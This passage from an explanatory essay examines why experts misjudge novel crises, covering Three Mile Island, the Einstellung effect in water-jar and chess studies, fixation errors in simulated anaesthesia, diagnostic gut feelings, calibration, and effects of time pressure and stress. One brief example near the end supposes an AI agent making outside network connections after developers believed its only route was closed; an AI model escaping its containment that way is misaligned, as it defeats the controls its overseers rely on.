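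Derivan argues that the root cause was Babcock & Wilcox's training, which taught operators the wrong response because the company did not understand how its own reactor would behave. His best evidence is that about a dozen operators at two plants, 18 months apart, made the same decision and believed it was right, which carelessness is unlikely to explain.

Derivan is also defending his own crew, and some of his argument is speculation. He suspects that investigators understood the company's mistake but left it out, partly because a lawsuit between the plant's owner and Babcock & Wilcox was coming, but he offers no direct evidence that the omission was deliberate. The two sides settled in 1983, so no court decided who was liable. The Kemeny Commission did state that the regulator, the plant's owner and its suppliers shared the misunderstanding behind the operators' actions.

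Training explains the decision to cut the injection much better than it explains why the crew missed the open valve for the next two hours. The Davis-Besse crew had learned the same rule and still found their open valve in about 20 minutes. The crew at Three Mile Island had more alarms and a second fault to distract them, which makes their delay easier to understand, but they also had more than two hours of evidence that water was escaping.

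### Was intuition at fault?

The Kemeny Commission describes operators' first actions in an emergency as "almost automatic and unthinking", which fits the definition of expert intuition. But Frederick was also applying a rule that he could state and his instructors had drilled into him. A slower operator reasoning from the same rule and gauge might well have cut the injection too. Managers who arrived later, and had no part in that first decision, were also slow to realise how much water the reactor had lost. Time to think only helped so much when people misunderstood the gauge. This is one reason emergency procedures written after the accident let operators respond to the plant's condition before identifying the fault.

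The accident does not show that drilled reactions usually fail. It is famous because one did fail, and nobody has counted how often the same reaction protected a plant. The operators had good reason to trust the pressurizer level in general. But they needed to know how often a high level had meant enough water while the pressure was falling, and they had no such cases to remember.

Later in the week, officials made a serious mistake by trusting a wrong calculation. Hydrogen from the damaged fuel had formed a bubble inside the reactor, a problem the regulator's staff had never analysed. Some of them calculated that the bubble would soon contain enough oxygen to explode, and the regulator's leaders began planning to recommend a wider evacuation. A Babcock & Wilcox employee and several of the regulator's staff had correctly said this could not happen, but senior officials relied on the wrong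 figures until Sunday, when outside laboratories and two other reactor makers confirmed that there was no danger of an explosion.

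## Why do experts hold on to a familiar reading of a new problem?

The crew at Three Mile Island kept to their first diagnosis for more than two hours, despite growing evidence against it. Psychologists describe three ways experienced people get stuck like this. In the Einstellung effect, a familiar solution stops people from finding a better one, sometimes after only a few minutes' practice. In cognitive entrenchment, an expert's mental models of a field become rigid over years of experience. In a fixation error, like the crew's, people fail to revise their diagnosis, usually while the problem is still unfolding.

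These ideas are easy to confuse, but they rest on different experiments, and some of those experiments don't compare experts with beginners at all.

### Luchins's water jars

In 1942 the American psychologist Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out an amount of water using three unmarked jars. In an example given by Bilalić and McLeod (2014), in *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones*, the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100. The solution is to fill the largest jar, then pour from it to fill the 21-unit jar once and the 3-unit jar twice:

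127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100

Luchins gave people five problems in a row that could be solved by filling the second jar, then pouring off enough to fill the first jar once and the third jar twice. This method also worked on a later problem, with jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20, but it was much quicker to fill the first jar and pour off 3. More than 80 percent of people missed the shorter method. The next problem, with jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25, could be solved only by the short method. *Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) reports that 64 percent failed to solve it, compared with 5 percent of people who had not practised the long method.

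In *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, Crooks and McNeil (2009) tested Luchins's view that practice beyond the first problem made no difference. They gave 81 students between 0 and 40 practice problems that used a long method, then a problem that needed a short one. Of the students with no practice, 95 percent solved it, compared with 43 percent of those who had done 40 practice problems. The students with the most practice were also the fastest at the long method. Each group had only about 14 students, and 40 nearly identical sums may have bored them, but the result suggests that the same practice can make people quicker and less flexible.

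### A checkmate that hides a shorter one

Solving a few water jar problems doesn't make someone an expert, so Bilalić and colleagues turned to chess, where ratings measure skill precisely. They showed 34 strong players a position and asked for the shortest way to win. One way was the smothered mate, a sequence taught to all young players, in which White gives up the queen to make Black's own pieces block their king's escape. It took five moves, while a less familiar checkmate took three.

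Every player saw the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter. The researchers also made a second version of the position, with one black bishop moved so that the smothered mate no longer worked. They gave this version to the players who had missed the shorter mate, and to 24 weaker players who had not seen the original.

| Playing level | Standard deviations above the average player | Found the short mate when the familiar one was possible | Found it when the familiar one was impossible |
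|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster | 5.5 | 100% | not tested |
| International master | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Master | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate master | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | not in the main test | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | not in the main test | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | not in the main test | 0% |

When a familiar checkmate was available, masters did about as well as class B players did without one. At each level below grandmaster, the familiar solution lowered experts' performance by about three standard deviations of skill. Between two players that far apart, the weaker would almost never win a game. The groups were small, but a second experiment with four other positions found a drop of about the same size.

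Lack of effort doesn't explain why some chess players missed the shorter checkmate, since they searched for eight or nine seconds, about as long as those who found it. Other experts underestimated how often players would miss it. Twelve who saw both solutions predicted that 74 percent of masters would find the shorter one, and one of the twelve said that no master would miss it.

The researchers then tracked the eyes of candidate masters (*Why good thoughts block better ones*, 2008). The players said they were looking for a better solution, but their eyes stayed mostly on the squares that mattered for the smothered mate. In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (2010), Bilalić and colleagues explain that recognising a situation directs attention to whatever fits it and away from whatever doesn't. In Klein's model, this helps make experts fast, but in the chess position it also kept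 the players from seeing the signs of a better solution.

The familiar solution kept distracting players after the position was altered to remove it. Experts who began with the altered position found the short mate in 37 seconds, while comparable experts who had already studied the original took 78 seconds, even though they knew the position better.

A familiar idea is most likely to trap experts when it works fairly well. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, compared 17 experts with 17 unrated club players. Eight players in each group chose the familiar move when it was good but not the best, but no expert chose it when it was a blunder. Experts have to recognize a blunder to reject it, though. In one of Bilalić and colleagues' positions, the familiar move led to a forced loss, and only 13 percent of candidate masters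 found the right move.

### Why the strongest players escaped

Like everyone else, the grandmasters noticed the smothered mate first, but they found the shorter mate in a median of seven seconds. Bilalić and colleagues concluded that the way to avoid inflexibility is "not less expertise but more".

Bilalić and colleagues showed the original position to several players below candidate master, and all of them missed the short mate. Later writers sometimes report the opposite. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026), for example, cites the chess studies as showing that less experienced players found the better solution that experts overlooked.

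Stronger players probably do better because they have met the rarer pattern more often, so it comes to mind in the few seconds they spend looking. To reduce this advantage, Bilalić and colleagues gave twelve specialists in one opening three positions from it. A standard plan worked in the first position. In the second, a bishop stood on a different square and the plan failed, as all the specialists knew. In the third, the bishop was still there, but a knight had moved and the plan worked again. Four of the five grandmasters saw this, but none of the seven weaker players did. Most players who failed had thought of the plan but rejected it for a familiar reason that no longer applied.

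This result gives some reason to trust experts in a crisis that combines known parts in a new way, because the grandmasters noticed how a second change cancelled the first. But Bilalić and colleagues attribute even this success largely to what the grandmasters already knew about chess, so there is less reason to trust experts in a new type of crisis.

### Does a career harden the mind?

The chess players' difficulty came from one idea in one position, but inflexibility can also develop slowly. In *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility* (2010), Dane defined cognitive entrenchment as a high level of stability in a person's schemas, their organised knowledge of how a field works. Earlier research suggested that people become less flexible as they gain expertise. Dane argued that they can avoid this, because entrenchment also depends on their work environment and where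 they direct their attention. For example, someone whose field keeps changing has to keep revising what they know.

Much of the evidence that expertise reduces flexibility comes from changing the rules of a familiar task. Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg had people play a modified bridge game against a computer. Changes to the game's underlying structure troubled experts more than novices, while changes to its appearance troubled novices more. *Emergence is Overrated* cites a 1991 study in which expert accountants found it harder than novices did to apply a tax law that had replaced an older one. In another experiment, people who knew a lot about baseball did worse on word puzzles that brought misleading baseball terms to mind.

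Bilalić and colleagues object that these studies tested people outside their expertise, since no one is yet an expert at bridge with new rules. The experts also still played the changed game better than the novices, even though they had more trouble adapting. A more controlled repeat of a 1995 study also contradicted its finding that waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging how the surface of a liquid lies in a tilted glass. In the repeat, people with such experience were better.

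The objection is a good answer to the claim that experts are rigid in their own field. It matters less for an AI crisis, where familiar-looking systems may follow new rules, as the modified bridge game did.

Later research is suggestive but indirect. Scientific American's *Why Too Much Experience Can Backfire* describes an experiment in which a trivia quiz made some participants feel like experts, and they were then less willing to leave a badly performing investment fund. The quiz had nothing to do with investing, so the experiment shows the effect of feeling knowledgeable, not of long experience. European CEO's *Why expertise can lead to bad decision-making* reports a 2016 study that linked expert-heavy boards to worse company performance. One of the researchers, John Almandoz, suggested that cognitive entrenchment was the cause, but struggling companies might also recruit more experts.

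Experts may also react badly to learning that they were wrong. Rutgers' *Expertise as a Liability?* describes experiments in which baseball fans and investors, treated as experts, made predictions in their own areas. At first they were overly precise 16.3 percent of the time, and novices 22.4 percent. After negative feedback, the experts' figure rose to 27.1 percent and the novices' fell to 13.2 percent. This is worrying for a crisis in which the first diagnosis is wrong. But none of these studies measured how fixed anyone's mental models were, so the evidence for entrenchment is weaker than the evidence for the Einstellung effect.

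### Fixation in the operating theatre

Anaesthetists study fixation errors because they often have to diagnose a problem while treating it, and the patient can get worse in the meantime. Jenny Rudolph watched 39 doctors in advanced anaesthesia training handle such a problem in a realistic simulated operating theatre. *The Dynamics of Diagnosing* (Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll, 2008) describes the case of a 29-year-old woman who urgently needs her appendix removed and whose blood oxygen is falling. Mucus has partly blocked her breathing tube, so some air gets through, but not enough to keep her alive. An asthma attack or a collapsed lung would also be plausible, though some evidence contradicts each.

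Véronique De Keyser and David Woods distinguished three types of fixation error, which the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation explains in *On Reducing Fixation Errors*. In a "this and only this" error, people consider only one diagnosis, so a doctor might keep treating this patient for asthma. In an "everything but this" error, they never consider the correct diagnosis, so the doctor might investigate everything except the breathing tube. In an "everything is okay" error, they don't accept that there is a problem, so the doctor might blame a faulty monitor.

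Rudolph grouped the doctors by how they worked.

| What the doctors did | Number | Share | Average number of diagnoses considered | Average treatment steps per diagnosis | Solved the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled | 2 | 5% | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Fixated on one diagnosis | 11 | 28% | 3.8 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Jumped between diagnoses | 17 | 44% | 6.1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Adapted | 9 | 23% | 5.0 | 3.6 | 7 |

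The fixated doctors did think of other diagnoses, but they returned to their favourite ten times on average, nearly twice as often as those who jumped or adapted. Seventeen doctors failed in the opposite way, which was the most common failure. They had plenty of ideas but dropped each one before taking enough steps to rule it out, so advice to keep an open mind would not have helped them.

Morrison and colleagues built a computer model to explain the difference. A simulated doctor has a leading diagnosis and an alternative. Each treatment step produces new evidence, but the doctor gives it less weight the more plausible the leading diagnosis seems. Meanwhile the alternative gains plausibility, and if it overtakes the leading diagnosis, the doctor switches to it and begins a new series of steps. In the main runs, the first three diagnoses were wrong and the fourth was right.

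When confidence greatly reduced the weight given to evidence, the doctor never abandoned the first diagnosis. When confidence had very little effect, the doctor reached the right diagnosis but gave it up before the evidence could confirm it. When the effect was moderate, the doctor went through the three wrong diagnoses and reached the right one. Acting faster also helped, because the evidence arrived before the doctor lost patience. *The dynamics of action-oriented problem solving* (2009), the published version by Rudolph, Morrison and Carroll, concludes that some confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for existing beliefs, can help people solve problems.

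The researchers designed the model to reproduce the behaviour they had seen, so it offers a possible explanation rather than independent proof. The study also included neither beginners nor doctors with decades of experience, so it shows that trained people often fixate, but not that training made them do so. *No simple fix for fixation errors* (2010), by Fioratou, Flin and Glavin, connects such errors to laboratory puzzles that make people fixate, which suggests that the tendency is not limited to experts.

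### Practice that keeps experts flexible

In 1986 the psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki distinguished routine experts from adaptive experts. Routine experts carry out a procedure quickly and accurately as long as conditions stay the same. Adaptive experts also understand why the procedure works, so they can change it when conditions change.

Next Level Lab's *Adaptive Expertise* (2021), from a research group at Harvard, gives the example of Malik, who casts metal parts for machines. He has learned over the years to make very consistent parts, but loses his job when manufacturing methods change. His skill at one casting process may be of little use to his next employer, but his knowledge of how metals respond to heat could help him learn another.

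Hatano and Inagaki thought that people were more likely to become adaptive experts if their work varied, if they could experiment without losing much when they failed, and if those around them valued understanding as well as quick results. The simulator that the Three Mile Island operators trained on offered almost none of these conditions.

Chess is much closer to what Hatano and Inagaki recommended, because almost every game soon reaches a position the players have never seen. Bilalić and colleagues acknowledge that this may make chess players more flexible than people who repeat a fixed routine. They suggest that even highly practised people stay in control of what they do, since expert typists can stop within a couple of keystrokes of a mistake. But the typists are noticing slips in a familiar task, which is easier than realising that the task has changed.

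### When would a beginner do better?

Experts can lose their advantage without becoming worse than beginners. In *A Sharp Test of the Portability of Expertise*, Green, Rao and Rothschild (2016) gave experts a task with the same logic as one they were good at, but without the familiar context. The experts did much worse. The rules of thumb they had relied on were tied to the familiar context, so they had little to use in the new task, which is different from being misled by what they knew.

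Experience can make a problem harder for an expert than for a beginner only if three conditions hold. The problem must look familiar enough to bring the old answer to mind, the old answer must not fail quickly and obviously, and the beginner must be able to find the right answer without the expert's knowledge. Luchins's last problem met the third condition because anyone can subtract 3 from 28. The new tax law may have met it too, since a novice could read the law without confusing it with the old one.

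Familiarity could mislead experts in parts of an AI crisis. If a new model responds differently from its predecessor to the same instruction, an engineer who knows the old model well may misread a test log that a newcomer would read correctly. The newcomer has an advantage only if the log is clear enough to understand without experience.

Many problems are too hard for beginners even when nothing distracts them. After the researchers had removed the familiar mate, every candidate master found the three-move mate, but none of the average chess players did. A person with no medical training would not have fixated on asthma in the simulated operating theatre, but would not have known how to clear the breathing tube either.

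## Can experts tell when a situation lies outside their experience?

An expert who misreads a new problem can still slow down, ask for help or hand over to someone else, but only after noticing that the problem is new. Kahneman and Klein believe that experts can be good at recognizing abnormal situations, and regard this ability as part of real expertise. They mention doctors who sense that a patient fits no familiar disease and begin a deliberate search for the cause. Yet people, including experts, can't reliably tell which of their own intuitions come from skill.

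Experts can be good at noticing anomalies but poor at judging their own intuitions, because the two judgments depend on different evidence. To notice an anomaly, an expert compares the situation with what years of similar cases have taught them to expect, and the mismatch is visible, for example in a patient's skin or on a gauge. To judge an intuition, the expert would have to know how it arose, and people are seldom aware of that. A diagnosis based on hundreds of patients comes to mind in the same way as one based on a superficial resemblance. A doctor may therefore rightly sense that one patient's illness is unusual and be wrongly certain about the next patient's.

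### How experts notice that something is wrong

In *Problem detection* (2004), Klein, Pliske and colleagues studied how people first suspect that events are going wrong. They reviewed a collection of more than 1,000 incidents that nurses, weather forecasters, naval officers and others had described in interviews, and interviewed a few more firefighters and surgeons.

In one incident, an experienced nurse supervising a trainee noticed that a baby in an incubator had mottled skin and was the wrong colour. The chart showed that its temperature was unstable, and its heel was still bleeding several minutes after a blood test. The nurse told the doctor at once that the baby was in serious trouble, and he started antibiotics. The trainee had noticed the temperature dropping, but she thought the baby was cold and turned up the heat in the incubator.

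An earlier theory held that people detect a problem when small discrepancies add up past a threshold. Klein and colleagues argue that people often can't see a discrepancy until they have another explanation in mind. The trainee could probably tell mottled skin from normal skin, but didn't know of an illness that would make the mottling important. The experienced nurse did, so she was switching from one familiar pattern to another. In a new type of crisis, the expert has no second familiar pattern to switch to, and can at most notice that the first one doesn't fit.

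Experts can also notice that something expected has not happened. During the 1991 Gulf War, an American naval commander received a report that Iraq had fired an Exocet anti-ship missile in his direction. He prepared his crew to defend the ship, but noticed that none of the other ships nearby was reporting a missile. He concluded that the report was probably wrong and turned his main attention elsewhere, while keeping his defences ready. There was no missile. He could draw that conclusion from the other ships' silence only because he knew what they would do in a real attack.

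These stories show what experts can notice, but not how often they miss something. They come from memory, and Klein and colleagues treated them as a source of hypotheses rather than a test.

### How reliable is a doctor's sense of alarm?

*Consensus on gut feelings in general practice* describes discussions in which 28 Dutch family doctors distinguished a sense of reassurance from a sense of alarm. A sense of alarm is an uneasy feeling that something doesn't fit, and a doctor may have it without a diagnosis or any objective argument. It is closer to what an unprecedented situation requires, because the doctor can feel it without knowing what is wrong.

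In *Prospective Observational Study on the Prevalence and Diagnostic Value of General Practitioners' Gut Feelings* (2022), Oliva-Fanlo, March and colleagues asked 155 doctors in Spain to record their feelings after seeing 1,487 patients with new complaints. The doctors felt alarm in 22 percent of the consultations. Two months later, 64 patients had a new diagnosis of cancer or another serious disease, and the doctors had felt alarmed about 59 percent of them. But only 12 percent of the alarms were followed by such a diagnosis.

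The sense of alarm was still informative. Patients who alarmed their doctor were about five times as likely to receive a serious diagnosis as those who did not. Part of the difference may be due to alarmed doctors ordering more tests and so finding more disease.

Results for children are less encouraging. *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* covers 8,394 children in England with coughs and chest infections. After adjustment for other factors, a doctor's feeling that something was wrong did not predict which children would need to come back. The feeling may have added little to signs the doctors had already recorded, such as fast breathing. *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling in recognition of serious bacterial infections* also found that gut feeling was of limited use, especially among trainees, which suggests that it improves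 with experience.

All these studies measured whether doctors could sense serious illness, not whether they could sense that a case was new to them. A doctor may feel alarmed because a patient looks like others who turned out to have cancer, in which case the doctor is recognizing a familiar pattern. The studies therefore give only a rough idea of how well experts recognize unfamiliar situations.

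### Confidence on easy and hard cases

Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. Meyer and colleagues (2013) measured it by giving 118 American physicians four written cases, two easier and two harder. The physicians received each case in stages, from the patient's history to test results, and after each stage listed possible diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10.

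The physicians correctly diagnosed 55.3 percent of the easier cases but only 5.8 percent of the harder ones, a drop of about 90 percent. Their average confidence fell by only 11 percent, from 7.2 to 6.4. Physicians who were more confident asked for fewer additional tests. *Bold and Wrong*, published by the medical insurer CRICO, notes that most physicians did not seek more tests or consultations on the harder cases, even though those were the ones where they needed help.

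With only two hard cases, the result depends heavily on which ones the researchers chose. If they chose cases that tend to deceive doctors, any group would look more overconfident than it is with ordinary patients. A case can also be hard without being new.

But the wider evidence supports the same conclusion. Aiyer, Higham and Yeung, in *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*, reviewed 77 studies, 33 of which analysed calibration. Confidence often matched accuracy poorly, whatever the clinician's experience, although some groups were underconfident. Additional information made clinicians more confident even when it had no diagnostic value. When researchers supplied a false patient history, both novices and experienced clinicians tended towards the wrong diagnosis and remained fairly confident. Experienced clinicians did seem better at recognising complex cases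 and adjusting their confidence, which gives some support to Klein's more hopeful view.

Weather forecasters do much better. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, reported that American forecasters could give reliable probabilities for both. The US National Weather Service had added the probability of rain to its public forecasts nationwide in 1965. Forecasters know by the next day whether it rained, but doctors often never learn whether they were right, because a patient who doesn't return may have recovered or gone to another doctor.

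Feedback probably explains much of this difference, since Aiyer and colleagues found studies in which feedback during training improved doctors' calibration. Forecasters can also consult computer forecasts before giving their own, which may explain some of the difference.

Good calibration can also break down when conditions change. Official American forecasts of temperature and rainfall months ahead were biased between 1995 and 1998, apparently because those years were warmer and wetter than the 1961–1990 baseline. Forecasters must relearn how confident to be when the past stops being a good guide, which may happen with each new generation of AI models.

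Kahneman and Klein observe that weather forecasters and engineers usually resist requests for judgments outside their expertise. A forecaster knows that colleagues elsewhere understand the weather there better, and an engineer knows that a question about chemicals belongs to a chemical engineer. These experts can recognize the limits of their skill by knowing what their colleagues do better, so they don't have to sense those limits. This helps less in a new type of crisis, where no colleague has the missing experience.

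### Why a quick answer feels right

Ackerman and Thompson (2017), in *Meta-Reasoning*, review experiments on the feeling of rightness, which is how right a person's first answer seems to them. In a typical experiment, people give their first answer to a problem, often against a deadline, rate how right it feels, and then have time to reconsider. People with a strong feeling of rightness spend little time rethinking and seldom change their answer, while those with a weak one think longer and change it more often.

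The feeling that an answer is right is an unreliable guide to where more effort is needed, because it depends heavily on how quickly the answer comes. Quick answers feel right whether or not they are. In one experiment, people saw a puzzle, such as an anagram, followed by a proposed solution, and judged whether the solution was correct. They accepted solutions more often when these appeared 50 milliseconds after the puzzle than after 150 or 300 milliseconds, even if the solutions were wrong.

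Familiar material also makes people more confident in their reasoning, although their background knowledge can lead them to worse conclusions. They expect the anagram HIWEN to be easier than HNWEI because they can pronounce it, but HIWEN is harder to solve.

People sometimes sense their mistakes. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In experiments with this kind of problem, people had a stronger sense of error after wrong answers than after right ones. The experiments gave them no chance to reconsider, so it isn't clear whether this feeling would have made them do so.

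Most of this research used short puzzles, not professional decisions. Where experts have real skill, their quick answers are often right, so they have good reason to associate speed with accuracy. But an old answer can come to mind just as quickly when it no longer applies.

### When a new situation looks familiar

A new situation is hardest to recognize when it looks like an old one. The visible signs match a known pattern, so an answer comes quickly and feels right, and the expert sees no reason to look further. Experts become alarmed only when they notice a mismatch, and at first there may be none to notice. The operators at Three Mile Island, for example, took the high water level as an ordinary sign that the loop had plenty of water.

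Klein and colleagues describe a naval exercise in which the commander of a cruiser expected a raid by about 40 aircraft. When six appeared, he took them for the first group, because he knew from experience that large raids often arrive in groups of six to eight. He sent four aircraft to intercept them and prepared for the rest of the raid. The six were a decoy. More than 30 others soon approached from another direction, and by then it was too late for the cruiser to stop them at a safe distance.

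A simple calculation indicates how little comfort to take from the absence of alarm. Let d be the chance that an expert feels alarmed in a new situation, and f the chance of a false alarm in an ordinary one. If the expert feels no alarm, then

odds that the situation is new = previous odds × (1 − d) / (1 − f)

If experts detected novelty as well as the Spanish doctors detected serious disease, they would feel alarm in 59 percent of new situations (d = 0.59) and 21 percent of ordinary ones (f = 0.21). The absence of alarm would then roughly halve the odds that a situation is new, lowering a 25 percent chance to about 15 percent. If a new situation looks exactly like an ordinary one, d equals f, and the absence of alarm leaves the chance at 25 percent.

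Contrary evidence usually appears later, but by then the expert may have a habit of explaining it away. Klein and colleagues propose, as a hypothesis for others to test, that people who have already explained away several small discrepancies will be slower to accept a decisive one. This would help explain why, in studies of emergencies at power plants and steel mills, newcomers often found the right diagnosis after the original team got stuck.

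### Checks that do not depend on feeling sure

A team can look for novelty without asking how confident anyone feels, by putting three questions to whoever has made the diagnosis:

- Which earlier cases does this resemble, and how did they end?
- What would be surprising if it happened in the next hour?
- How many facts have we had to explain away?

Asking an expert for earlier cases applies Kahneman and Klein's advice to judge an intuition by the environment and the expert's history of learning in it. The cases have to match the whole situation, not just its most obvious sign. The Three Mile Island operators knew of no case that combined a high water level with falling pressure. An expert who cannot name a matching case may still be right. The neonatal nurses, for example, could not at first explain how they recognised infections. The lack of a matching case is therefore a reason to gather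 more evidence, not to dismiss the intuition.

Predicting the next hour prepares people to notice when something expected doesn't happen, as the commander did when no other ship reported the missile. A surgeon removing a gallbladder through small incisions told the interviewers that the team would switch to open surgery if they could not identify a particular duct within another five minutes. A limit chosen in advance is harder to explain away later. The prediction is useful only if the rival explanations imply different outcomes. An AI developer that believed it had closed an agent's only route to the internet could write down that any further outside connection would prove it wrong.

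Counting the facts a team has explained away can show how much its diagnosis depends on excuses, each of which may seem reasonable by itself. But some excuses are correct. Another nurse in Klein and colleagues' collection thought that a large, pale, shaking newborn had low blood sugar, although a quick test gave an acceptable result. She repeated the test several times, suspected that it was faulty or that she was doing it wrong, and finally asked the laboratory to check. The baby's blood sugar was dangerously low. The nurse was right to explain away the quick test's result, but she also sought independent confirmation. A team that is explaining away more and more facts should also ask for an independent test.

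These three checks follow from research on how experts notice anomalies, not from trials of the checks themselves. The closest method researchers have tested is explicitly asking people to consider alternatives, which improved clinicians' accuracy and calibration in a study cited by Aiyer and colleagues. A prompt to look for warning signs of serious illness made clinicians more confident on simple cases but no more accurate. Telling them to reflect without further guidance did not seem to help, and neither did training courses.

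Some evidence also supports consulting other people. In the one study of group diagnosis that Aiyer and colleagues found, a panel from several specialities was better calibrated than a single clinician. The panel was also more confident, so a team that has never seen a problem before may become more certain after discussing it, even if it has learned nothing new.

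## What do stress and time pressure do to expert decisions?

An expert who notices that a problem is new may still have too little time to think about it, or may be too frightened to think well. Time pressure and stress usually come together in a crisis, but they have different effects. Time pressure limits how much anyone can think before acting, even someone playing five-minute chess for fun, who is in no danger. Acute stress is the mind and body's response to a threat, and it can change how people think even when they have plenty of time. A patient waiting a week for test results, for example, may be badly stressed. A later deadline would therefore help more with time pressure than with stress.

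### What chess players lose when they play fast

Chess is useful for studying time pressure because the same players play slow and fast games, and computers can check their moves. If strong players find good moves mostly by recognising them, as their memory for patterns suggests, they should play only slightly worse with less time to think.

Roberta Calderwood, Gary Klein and Beth Crandall tested the effect of time pressure on chess players in 1988 by comparing ordinary games, at about two minutes a move, with speed games, at about five seconds. *Intuition in chess* (Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues, 2023) reports that masters played about as well in the speed games, but class B players, who are good amateurs, played worse. However, two grandmasters had rated the moves by their own judgment, and their ratings did not distinguish masters from class B players in the ordinary games. Since the ratings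 missed this large difference in skill, they could also have missed a moderate decline in the masters' play under time pressure.

In 2003, Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst instead used a computer to measure how often top grandmasters blundered. They compared fast games from six years of a tournament in Monaco, where players had less than 30 seconds a move, with slow games between the same players, at about three minutes a move. They generally counted a move as a blunder if the computer rated it at least 1.5 pawns worse than the best one. The grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in slow games and 6.85 in fast ones. They made 7.63 when they played fast without seeing the board, which was not reliably different from ordinary fast play.

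Chabris and Hearst called the loss substantial. Gobet, in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, replied that the same numbers could support recognition, because thinking time had fallen more than sixfold while blunders had risen by only 36.5 percent. For someone who makes 40 moves a game, that is an increase from one blunder every five games to one in a little under four. But Gobet also pointed out that the computer caught only gross mistakes, and that top players often lose by accumulating small ones, so the full loss may be larger than the blunders suggest.

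In *The effects of time pressure on chess skill* (2007), Frenk van Harreveld and colleagues examined the results of games on an internet chess server and in world championship matches. In both, the difference in skill between two players predicted the result less well when they had less time. They concluded that slow thinking is at least as important for strong players as for weak ones. That is plausible, but fast games may also contain more chance mistakes, which would make results harder to predict even if both players lost the same amount of skill.

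Jerad Moxley and colleagues (2012) let chess players think about a position for five minutes and compared the first move they mentioned with the one they finally chose. On complex positions, both strong and weak players tended to improve on their first move.

### Why the chess results seem to conflict

These studies measure different things. Masters' play can get worse when they play fast, even if it declines less than amateurs' play does. The word "expert" also covers a wide range of skill. Moxley's stronger group had an average rating of 2194, well below grandmaster level.

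*When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022) helps to reconcile the results by testing three levels of skill. It gave 34 players 15 seconds to choose a move, 45 seconds to list alternatives and another four minutes to reconsider. Players with an average rating of 2227, close to that of Moxley's group, chose better moves after thinking longer, and so did weaker players, but masters with an average rating of 2506 did not. With only ten masters and four positions, the study could easily have missed a small improvement among the masters. The evidence that they gained less than the others was only suggestive.

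Extra time helped in tactical positions, where players have to work out exact sequences of moves and one mistake can decide the game, but it made no reliable difference in strategic positions, which depend on long-term plans.

It is also easy to confuse the time players have with the time they choose to use. Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026), in *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, found that professionals' faster moves were better on average, even after accounting for the position's complexity and the time remaining. According to Silicon Canals, the study covered more than 215,000 moves in about 3,600 games. LMU's announcement of the study, *Complex decisions* (2026), is subtitled "The faster the better", which is easy to misread as advice to hurry.

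But Sunde and colleagues also found that players made worse moves under greater time pressure. A player who quickly sees a good move plays it, while one who doesn't keeps looking and may never find one. A long pause is therefore a sign of difficulty, and cutting it short would not make the problem easier. If an experienced colleague takes unusually long over a decision, that is some evidence that the case is unfamiliar.

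*Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) describes a program that imitates human players and takes their clocks into account. On 183,426 positions in which players had been short of time, it blundered about as often as they had. When the researchers set the clock to show plenty of time in the same positions, its blunder rate fell to 9 percent. This is evidence that lack of time causes mistakes, although the program only predicts what people would do.

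Pacific Standard's *Why Do People Make Mistakes in Chess (or Medicine or Driving)?* describes a study in which time had almost no effect on chess players' errors unless they had less than ten seconds for a move. The difficulty of the position mattered far more. In a position with five possible moves, making one more of them a blunder raised the error rate about as much as a 600-point drop in the player's rating.

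### What chess cannot show about new situations

The chess studies probably overstate how much thinking alone helps in a new type of crisis, because the rules of chess stay the same even when the position is new. A player who thinks for five more minutes can work out exactly which positions a sequence of moves would lead to. The chiefs at the burning oil pumping station had days to think, but they had no known rules for working out what their actions would lead to.

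The chess studies may also understate the value of waiting. Everything a chess player needs to know is already on the board, whereas people in a crisis can use the time to read logs, run tests or find someone who knows more. The studies also compare seconds with minutes, so they can't show whether a team would decide better after six hours than after one.

### How acute stress favours habit

People sometimes act because they want a particular result, which psychologists call goal-directed action, and sometimes out of habit, because a situation triggers a familiar response. Both usually lead to the same behaviour, so experimenters tell them apart by making the result less attractive and seeing whether people keep acting as before.

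In 2009, Lars Schwabe and Oliver Wolf tested whether stress makes people act from habit. Some participants held a hand in ice water while an experimenter watched and filmed them, and others held a hand in warm water. They then learned which choices on a screen would bring them chocolate milk or orange juice. Next they ate chocolate pudding or oranges until they wanted no more, which made the matching drink less appealing. The unstressed participants chose that drink less often, but the stressed ones kept choosing it. In a later experiment, Schwabe and Wolf applied the stress after people had learned the task, and it again made them act from habit. That order is closer to the situation of an expert who trains in calm conditions and then faces an emergency.

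A preference for a drink is very different from a professional decision, and habits are hard to produce in the laboratory. Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported in 2018 that more practice did not make people's behaviour more habitual in any of five experiments.

Across many experiments, stress makes decisions slightly worse on average. Katrin Starcke and Matthias Brand (2016) combined 32 datasets, covering 1,829 people, on decisions with uncertain outcomes. Stress made decisions worse by 0.17 standard deviations, so about 57 percent of stressed people would do worse than the average unstressed person. The effect was larger where taking risks was a bad strategy, and close to zero elsewhere. An expert who has to give up a familiar diagnosis needs working memory, which holds information in mind, and the ability to switch between ways of thinking. Grant Shields and colleagues reviewed 51 studies,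 also in 2016, and found that stress impaired both.

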